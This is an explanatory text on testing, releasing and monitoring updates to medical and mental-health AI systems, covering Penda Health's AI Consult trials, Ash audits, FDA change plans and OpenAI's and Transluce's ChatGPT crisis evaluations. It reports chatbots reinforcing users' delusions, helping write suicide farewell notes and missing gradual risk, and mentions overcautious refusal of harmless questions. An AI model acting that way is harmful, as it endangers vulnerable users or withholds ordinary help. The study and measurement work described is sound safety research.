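After a developer trains a fix for the asthma failure or adds a check around the model, someone has to decide whether the new version may be used with patients. A careful process starts with regression tests, a test on new held-out cases, and a silent trial in which the model runs alongside clinicians without influencing care. A limited release follows, with monitoring, incident review and, if something goes wrong, rollback to the old version.

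### Tests before anyone uses the new version

The team first runs every stored failure on the new version, together with the matching cases that reveal overcorrection. Each case needs more than one run because a model's answers vary. If the new version still gave the "see your doctor tomorrow" reply 5% of the time, ten runs would have a 60% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 60 runs.

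The team should write down what counts as a pass before it sees the test results. For a failure that could kill someone, a sensible rule is to block the release if the failure recurs even once. For awkward wording, it may be enough that the new version does no worse than the old one.

The team then runs the held-out test, which uses cases from recent conversations or from clinicians who didn't work on the fix. Once the team has read the failures and adjusted the model, those cases become regression tests, and the next release needs new held-out cases.

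### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, a team can rule out a failure rate above about 1%, and 3,000 clean trials rule out a rate above 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials in total if the team decides in advance to tolerate one failure.

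A model well within the limit can easily fail this test. One that fails on average once in 30,000 trials has a third of the allowed failure rate, but only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A model would need a failure rate of about one in 300,000 to pass 90% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If an LLM judge catches 80% of them, about the same share of the most harmful replies that the VERA-MH judges caught, the team needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. The trials must also resemble the cases the claim covers. Thirty thousand ordinary health questions might include only a few severe asthma attacks, so a clean result would be weak evidence of how the model handles them.

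### Why repeated runs are not new patients

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that most published safety tests for mental health are too small to detect rare failures. They repeated four published tests on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and on three versions of GPT-5, running each prompt or scripted conversation 100 times per model. One test has 30 questions about suicide, which gives 3,000 answers per model. Running each question 1,000 times would give 30,000 answers, but this wouldn't be equivalent to testing 30,000 patients.

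Their results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Clinicians had placed six of the questions in the highest risk category, where a direct answer is most dangerous. GPT-5.1 answered these directly in 13.67% of runs, but a single question with a rate of 81% accounts for nearly all of that. The other five average about 0.2%. Without that question, GPT-5.1 would have looked almost perfect in this category, however many times anyone ran the others.

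A standard formula estimates how many independent trials a set of repeated runs is worth:

effective trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per question − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers give about as much information as 59 independent ones. If none of the answers failed, that would rule out only failure rates above about 5%, whereas treating all 3,000 as independent would put the limit at 0.1%. The 5% limit would apply only to questions like these 30, which researchers wrote and which aren't a random sample of what users send. The significance tests in *Beyond Simulations* treat every run as independent, so they overstate how certain the differences between the models are.

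Repeated runs are still useful for regression tests, which check how consistently a model answers one message.

The same test also shows why a release rule needs a clear definition of failure. The test counts direct answers, including those to harmless questions about national statistics. The GPT-5 models answered the lowest-risk questions directly every time, while Ash did so in about 5% of runs. Ash's low overall rate of direct answers therefore reflects some unnecessary caution as well as safety.

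### Silent running and limited release

In silent running, the new version processes real cases, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. The team compares that output with what the clinicians did. Running on real cases reveals problems that a test set may not contain, such as missing data, slow responses or too many alerts. Consumer chatbots have no clinician working alongside them, but a developer can still run the new version on recent messages without showing users its answers.

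A limited release then lets a small group use the output under close supervision. Reiter describes a trial in which 100 patients used Google's AMIE before an appointment while physicians watched and could stop the session. The physicians stopped no sessions, but in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to 3%, so it justifies a larger trial more than an unsupervised release.

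The size of the release also determines how soon a rare failure is likely to appear. At 1,000 conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing within 30 days, but someone still has to notice it.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, took most of these steps with AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the rollout in unusual detail. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and see patients of every age.

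In the first version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The second version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the record and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns, yellow means a notice the clinician may open, and red means a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision in every case.

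Testing with clinicians changed much of this design:

- Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.
- Acknowledging one red alert could set off another check on an unfinished note, which caused a chain of pop-ups. Engineers changed the trigger.
- Early prompts produced red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were reasonable to point out but unrealistic to fill in every visit. Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red alerts for missing vital signs.
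- Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.
- Once many clinicians used the tool at the same time, it became too slow. Only watching them at work revealed this, and Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average.

Penda gave AI Consult to half its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and ran it silently for the other half. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

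### What the Penda figures measure

The study covered 15 clinics, where 57 clinicians had AI Consult and 49 did not. Its abstract gives 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table covers the main period, from 1 March. Its last column is calculated from the published reductions.

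| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Approximate error rate, without → with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 28% → 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 35% → 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 57% → 49% |

The physicians still found treatment errors in about half the visits with AI Consult. Even when the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, they found an error 34% of the time, so clinicians shouldn't treat a green rating as approval.

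Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic but did not randomise patients, who saw whichever clinician was available. The two groups of visits differed somewhat in location, but adjusting for clinic, age and other factors changed the results little. The effect of coaching is less certain. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards, which Korom and colleagues take as evidence that active coaching helped. But Penda also made the tool faster and improved its prompts during that first month, clinicians had time to get used to it, and no group used the finished tool without coaching.

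A larger problem is that the physicians judged notes rather than patients. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end), and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa = 0.22 to 0.29). When GPT-4.1 rated visits using the same form, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model also wrote the advice. A developer who monitors releases with an LLM judge could overestimate improvements in the same way.

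Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The trial that followed

The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested the same tool's effect on patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

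Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, which matters because patients were spread unevenly, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and under 9% of the control group. Adjusting is reasonable, but the evidence of a benefit is weak because the adjustment changed the direction of the result.

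Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI Consult. But the trial found no significant difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. This strengthens the suspicion that notes improved more than care did. The tool may also have had less effect because clinicians in the trial had no extra incentives to use it.

The reviewers also checked 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Letting clinicians overrule the software protects patients from bad alerts, but here clinicians also disregarded much good advice. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

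NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) and the trial's abstract both call AI Consult safe. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. However, with no linked events among 4,693 patients, the trial can rule out only a rate above about 1 in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues caution that it could not exclude rare harms.

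Errors outside the model can also disrupt a release. During the trial, an error in the record system's settings gave some control-group clinicians access to AI Consult. Staff found and corrected it quickly, but teams should check who can see which version after every update.

### Monitoring real conversations

After release, it is most useful to know how many dangerous cases the safeguards missed, but these are hard to count because nobody has flagged them. Stamatis and colleagues tried to count them in 20,000 conversations from users of the chatbot Ash who had agreed to the use of their data. Ash has two safeguards for suicide and self-harm. The chatbot can refer the user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier can display a banner.

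An LLM judge read every conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and found 80 that did involve risk. In 77, the chatbot had provided crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-harm but not suicide, and the user received no crisis resources during the conversation.

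Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. But the psychologists judged that 264 of the 800 involved no risk, so at most 536 were real cases, and the failure rate among those was at least 0.56%. Having two safeguards is valuable because the classifier alone missed at least 15% of the real cases that the audit found.

The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because psychologists didn't read conversations that the judge had passed. The judge could easily miss the same hints of suicidal thoughts that the classifier misses. A better audit would include a random sample of the 19,200 unflagged conversations. If psychologists read 300 of these and found no missed cases, there could still be up to about 192 in the full set. If they read 3,000 and found none, that limit would fall to about 19.

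All three misses in the two-month audit came from the first month. This isn't evidence of improvement, because the researchers changed the review rule between the two months. In the first month, psychologists reviewed any uncaught conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings. In the second, they reviewed only those it had flagged in at least three. To compare releases, a team has to keep its review method fixed or apply the new method to the old data.

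Ash failed far less often in this audit than in the published tests, but the results can't be compared directly because the tests used deliberately difficult prompts and ran the chatbot without its classifier, while the audit covered ordinary conversations with the complete system. The audit did not count false alarms. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

### Incident review and rollback

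At Penda, any member of staff can report harm or a near miss, and the quality team reviews every report. There were 12 during the 2025 rollout, seven of them in the group with AI Consult. The tool did not cause harm in any of them, but the reports point to different fixes:

- In three cases in the AI Consult group, the tool had given a useful warning that the clinician didn't see or didn't act on. One was an infant with low oxygen who died. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not display reliably and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. The fix is to the interface and the logs.
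- In three others in that group, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, for example when a clinician prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Each of these can become a regression test.
- In three cases across the two groups, the record lacked the necessary information or the patient left early. No change to the model would have helped.

The remaining three reports came from the group in which AI Consult ran silently. In one, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had produced several red alerts that no clinician could see. It is unknown whether acting on them would have saved the patient. But the case shows that running the tool silently has an ethical downside, and it would be sensible to keep the silent period short and have a clinician review the most serious hidden alerts the same day.

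Some incidents call for rollback to the previous version. The team should decide in advance who may order a rollback at night or on a weekend, and what triggers one. A trigger could be one confirmed case of the model telling someone to wait during an emergency that the previous version handled correctly. The team also has to check that rollback is possible. A clinic that rents a model from a company can return to the old version only if that company still offers it. Because the old version has known failures too, a temporary run-time check is sometimes safer.

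### US rules for updating medical devices

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. This requirement suits products that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than a model that its maker wants to correct every month.

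Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application and, if the FDA accepts the plan, can make them without applying again. In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

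For an asthma triage device, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the emergency classifier on new clinician labels if the new version catches at least as many emergencies as the old one on a held-out test and doesn't raise many more false alarms. The plan couldn't extend the device from triage to prescribing, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. A plan is also difficult to write for a device built on another company's general-purpose model, since the device maker may not know how the next version will differ.

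The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health on 6 November 2025, when the FDA had not yet authorised any. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with depression, and then versions with less supervision. Its advice does not bind the FDA, and the meeting created no new duties for developers.

### Products outside the device rules

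Many of the systems in which clinicians find failures are not regulated as medical devices. US law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, along with much administrative and record-keeping software. It also excludes some tools that advise health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. A tool like AI Consult, which gives a reason for each alert, might qualify for this last exclusion, which doesn't cover advice for patients. But whether software is a device depends largely on the purpose its maker claims for it, so a general-purpose chatbot can answer questions about chest pain without FDA review.

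Some states have filled part of this gap with laws on companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, human-like conversations with users. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Under California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, operators must maintain a protocol against producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services and publish the details. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year.

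These laws require a protocol but don't set a maximum rate of missed cases. The reported number of referrals doesn't show how many cases a chatbot missed. A low number could mean that few users were at risk, or that the chatbot missed most of those who were. A chatbot that shows a crisis line to everyone would have a very high number.

### A test framework without pass marks

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that develops guidance for AI in health care, offers developers of wellness chatbots a voluntary set of tests. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists measures of usefulness, fairness, safety and cost. For each, it states the purpose, whether to use the measure before or after release, and whether it suits the developer, the organisation buying the product or both.

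Two of its recommendations fit the release sequence well. One is to group differently worded versions of the same crisis message and check whether the chatbot's safety advice stays the same. The other is to repeat VERA-MH, the test of responses to suicide risk, whenever the model changes.

The framework also warns against using a test or tool in a new setting without rechecking it. One crisis classifier it describes had a specificity of 99.2% on its developers' own data but 85.9% on outside data, so false alarms rose from about 1 in 125 harmless messages to about 1 in 7. Running the classifier silently in the new setting first would have revealed this increase before any alerts reached anyone.

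For many measures, CHAI gives no general pass mark and asks developers to set their own in advance. The research doesn't support a universal threshold, but this approach lets a developer choose one that its product already meets. For one test of therapy conversations, scored from 1 to 6, the framework suggests that teams review any model that scores below 4.0. No published model had scored above 4.0. Buyers would do better to ask what the threshold was, when the developer set it and how the product scored, not just whether it passed.

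### Should companies have to report incidents?

Reiter argues that governments should require chatbot companies to report safety problems and make it easy for users to report them too. The public record now depends largely on volunteers. The Human Line Project collects stories from users and the press, and the AI Incident Database covers AI harm of all kinds, but most people haven't heard of either. Mandatory reports would add the problems that companies see to this record, and would let one developer turn another's failure into a regression test before its own users run into it.

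His observation that no such duty exists applies to chatbots that aren't regulated as medical devices. Makers of medical devices already have to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. A company can therefore avoid reporting by making no medical claims for its product, even if people use it as they would a medical device.

There are serious objections to incident reporting. It is often impossible to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, and the conversation that might settle it is extremely private. Reports also don't show how common a problem is, and a company that looks hard for failures will report more than one that doesn't look. Companies may look less if each report could lead to a lawsuit.

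A reporting system may capture few of the errors that occur, even when staff take it seriously. Penda's received 12 reports from nearly 40,000 visits, while physicians who read a sample of the notes found treatment errors in about half of them. Incident reports are therefore a poor way to estimate error rates, but they are useful for finding failures that no one had thought to test for, such as the alerts that did not display.

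The objections are mostly reasons to keep the duty narrow. A workable rule would cover deaths, serious injuries and confirmed failures to respond to an emergency. It would protect users' identities and require companies to state how many health conversations they handled and how they searched for problems. Regulators could then distinguish a company with few failures from one that had hardly looked for them.

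## A case at scale: ChatGPT and mental health crises

In October 2025, OpenAI voluntarily published estimates of how often ChatGPT mishandles mental health crises and explained how it had tried to reduce these failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, that dealt with psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

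### How OpenAI made the update

The process had five steps:

1. OpenAI mapped the kinds of harm that might occur.
2. It began to measure them with tests, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Outside experts in mental health and safety reviewed its definitions and policies.
4. It trained the model further and changed the product around it.
5. It measured the results and made more changes where necessary.

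OpenAI uses the same written taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. The taxonomy on emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Another covers psychosis, mania and milder signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression.

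In one published example, a user many messages into a conversation writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges that they are scared and states plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers a short grounding exercise and suggests contacting a professional, a trusted friend or a crisis line.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, out of a network of nearly 300 clinicians. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies to mental health prompts, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or advising on the overall approach.

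OpenAI's only statement about the training is that it post-trained the model. It did not disclose the training method, the number of examples, how it divided the clinicians' work between training and testing, or whether it kept the test conversations out of the training data. Another developer could copy the five steps from this account but not reproduce the training.

### How many users are in crisis

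OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the suicide estimate to ChatGPT's claimed 900 million users, which gives about 1.35 million people a week. The same calculation for psychosis or mania gives about 630,000.

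These estimates are rough because false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is this rare. OpenAI acknowledges that small changes in its measurement methods could change the estimates significantly. The 0.15% figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while OpenAI's 0.05% figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. So dividing one by the other would not show how many such messages a person at risk sends.

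### Three kinds of evidence

OpenAI evaluated the update using real conversations, automated tests and clinicians' ratings. The fourth column of the table shows the automated test scores as reductions, the same form as the other results.

| Problem | Real conversations: reduction in non-compliant replies | Automated test: compliant replies | Automated test: reduction in non-compliant replies | Clinicians: reduction in undesired replies |
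|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% (507 replies) |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o |

Even in this form, the three figures don't measure the same improvement, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the August GPT-5 used as the baseline in the automated tests. OpenAI didn't publish the clinicians' ratings of the August GPT-5 or an automated score for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell which of the two earlier models performed worse.

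The graders differed too. Language models graded the automated tests against OpenAI's policies, while psychiatrists and psychologists rated the replies in the last column. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, and disagreement can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician mislabels 15% of replies at random, which would give about 75% agreement between two of them. If the true share of undesired replies fell from 50% to 20%, they would record a fall from 50% to 29%, so a 60% reduction would look like 42%. The automated grader may have been too lenient, but the smaller reductions the clinicians found don't prove it.

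The results from real conversations matter most for users but, like the audit of Ash, they leave out conversations that no system flagged. OpenAI also didn't publish absolute rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

"Compliant" is also a lower standard than it sounds. In the addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports nearly the same scores as the table for mental health and emotional reliance, but describes them as measuring whether the model avoided content that its policies disallow. A reply could pass that test without being especially helpful. The addendum's self-harm scores differ from the 77% and 91% in the table. They rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions, so the table's figures probably come from a different test or scoring method.

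### Why hard cases exaggerate the gain

OpenAI built its automated tests around its existing models' failures, so they favour a new model in a comparison with an old one.

Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of conversations, and their mistakes are unrelated. A team collects the conversations that the first model mishandled and gives them to the second. The first model's original replies score 0% and the second model's replies score about 90%, even though neither model is better overall. Two versions of GPT-5 would share many mistakes, so the real bias is smaller, but it is in the same direction.

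The scores fit this explanation. The two largest gains came on the mental health and emotional reliance tests, which were new and which OpenAI ran on the August model only in retrospect. The gain was much smaller for self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for longer. But OpenAI had also worked on self-harm for longer, so there may have been less left to improve. And selection can't explain why the new model got 92% of such hard cases right.

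The remaining 8% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use either. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card, these tests typically use very long conversations in which earlier replies contain bad behavior from past models, and the new model has to recover from it.

The tests became part of the safety review before each release, which allows fairer comparisons between later models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the October model, but better than the August one. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, improved on its predecessor. When GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, the commentator thezvi found no improvement on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and objected in *GPT 5.5* that the tests check only for policy violations. Scores above 90% left little room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds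 mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke a bad reply.

The October addendum also shows a drop in accuracy from 46% to 44% on a set of short factual questions, though this small difference may be due to chance. OpenAI reported no test of whether the model had become too cautious, for example by treating ordinary sadness as an emergency or interrupting a therapy exercise.

### Moving a conversation to another model

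OpenAI changed the product as well as the model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a month before the update, explains that ChatGPT already had a router to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. OpenAI planned to use the router to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked a different model. Its tests had shown that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

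By late October, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. It had also expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

These changes make the results from real conversations harder to interpret. Someone who had chosen an older model might get a better reply in October simply because a newer one answered, regardless of what the clinicians had contributed to its training. OpenAI credits the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to the improved model and the additional safeguards together, and gives no separate figure for either. It also hasn't published how often the router misses a person in distress or moves a conversation unnecessarily.

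### Risk that builds up over time

A router or a model can miss danger that becomes clear only over a long period. NPR reports on a 29-year-old American woman who died by suicide in February 2025, before any of these updates. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, in conversations totaling nearly 1,800 pages, while her parents and therapist didn't know she was suicidal.

Clinician-built tests point to the same weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from Mpathic, a company that leading AI developers pay for advice on high-risk conversations. Psychologists held long conversations with the models, following scenarios with explicit and subtle signs of risk. Almost all the models struggled with the subtle signs, and their advice tended to get worse as conversations went on.

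OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes meant to address this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier parts of a conversation when it interprets a later request. For instance, a request for help with a letter to one's family may mean something different after an hour of messages about hopelessness.

The second change carries information from one conversation to another. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes a safety summary, a short factual note about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when a serious safety concern makes it relevant. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to consider it. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it wouldn't help the man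 with asthma if he described his symptoms across two conversations.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult invented conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

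OpenAI gives no starting scores and doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If the 50% gain is relative, the earlier score was at most 67%. If it is in percentage points, the earlier score was at most 50%. Before the change, ChatGPT therefore failed to give the safe response in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Yet in October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in challenging long conversations. Both results can be right, because the later test focuses on risk that becomes clear only gradually. But a user who read the October figure would not have guessed how often the model could fail in such conversations.

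In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average of 4.34 could reflect many trivial slips or fewer serious errors, and the difference matters because a false summary could affect later conversations. If a summary recorded a novelist's plot as a real plan, ChatGPT might refuse the novelist's harmless requests for as long as it kept the summary. OpenAI found that quality in ordinary chats was broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between the two sets of replies.

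### Can outsiders check the results?

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements on real conversations because those conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute. Sheahan and Carroll, both OpenAI researchers, had five newer models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. An LLM judge then graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, including those related to mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance.

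Across all failure types, the estimated rates differed from OpenAI's internal ones by a factor of 3.6 on average, or 4.0 when the judge wasn't given the models' reasoning. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. But a 65% reduction is only a 2.9-fold change, so an outsider using this method probably couldn't confirm it. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, which makes them a poor test of risk that builds up slowly.

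### Transluce's simulated users

Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco that studies the behavior of AI systems, simulated the users instead. In August 2026 it published an evaluation of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult edge cases, and generated more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the evaluation, are less clear-cut.

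Because the same simulated users talked to every model, differences between the models are easier to interpret than in real traffic. The total number of conversations is large, but they involve only 157 users, so the results depend heavily on how well those users represent real people. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each model had about four with each user.

In this deliberately difficult test, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and more often helped users connect with other people. However, Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Chinese models did worse overall, reinforced delusions more often and rarely directed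 users to human support.

### When distress is part of a task

Many of the remaining failures happened when a model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that the writing was about the user. In the few remaining cases where a model helped someone prepare for death, it often did so by helping to write a farewell note.

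Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in an interview for Axios' *Study* (2026) that a friend had shown her fiction Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide. It included predictions of how Schwettmann might react.

Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and still write the farewell note. This is an improvement, since older models more often produced the harmful content with no such advice. But such a reply could still score well on a rubric that adds up points, because it expresses concern and lists a crisis line. Clinicians who label these replies therefore need to record the harmful part separately.

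Most people who write about death are not in danger, so refusing every dark story would be a poor fix. A better approach would be to train and test models on matched pairs, such as a novelist's scene and the same scene from someone who has described their own despair. OpenAI meant its May update to address this distinction, but its published results don't include a separate score for creative writing.

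### Consumer apps and developer interfaces

Most outside testers access a model through its programming interface (API), while consumers use apps that add instructions, routers and banners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps.

That is a disappointing result for the safeguards around the models, but it doesn't show that routing and safety summaries are useless. The test used separate conversations, so summaries carried from one conversation to another would probably have had little chance to help.

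The finding also doesn't mean that an API test can replace a test of the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and ChatGPT's interface. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation, and performance differed considerably between the API and the chat interface. Many of an app's replies can differ from the API's without the app being safer overall.

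Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because their developers had already removed them from the consumer apps. The figures of 69 to 82% may therefore not match what users experienced at the time.

### Who can take credit for the improvement

Transluce's results are good evidence that newer models from the leading developers handle obvious crises better than their predecessors. The comparison between generations used the API, so the improvement must come mainly from the models themselves rather than from routers and banners in the apps.

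But a new model differs from an old one in more than its safety training, and it might recognise a delusion better because it understands long conversations better. OpenAI's October update alone also can't explain improvement at several companies. OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the clinicians' replies and ratings, which would measure their effect.

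Transluce worked with three of the companies whose models it tested, though it calls its evaluation independent. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce also signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The cooperation probably improved the test, but it may have made the simulated users resemble ChatGPT and Claude users more than users of other chatbots.

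Transluce has published the transcripts, the rubrics, more than a million of the judges' results and a template of the agreements, so other researchers can look for errors or bias. But developers can now train on the same material, so future versions of the test will need new simulated users.

### A test of the teen version

The safeguards OpenAI announced in September 2025 included a notification to parents when ChatGPT detects that their teenager is in acute distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested this notification in the live product for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and those conversations triggered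 no alerts.

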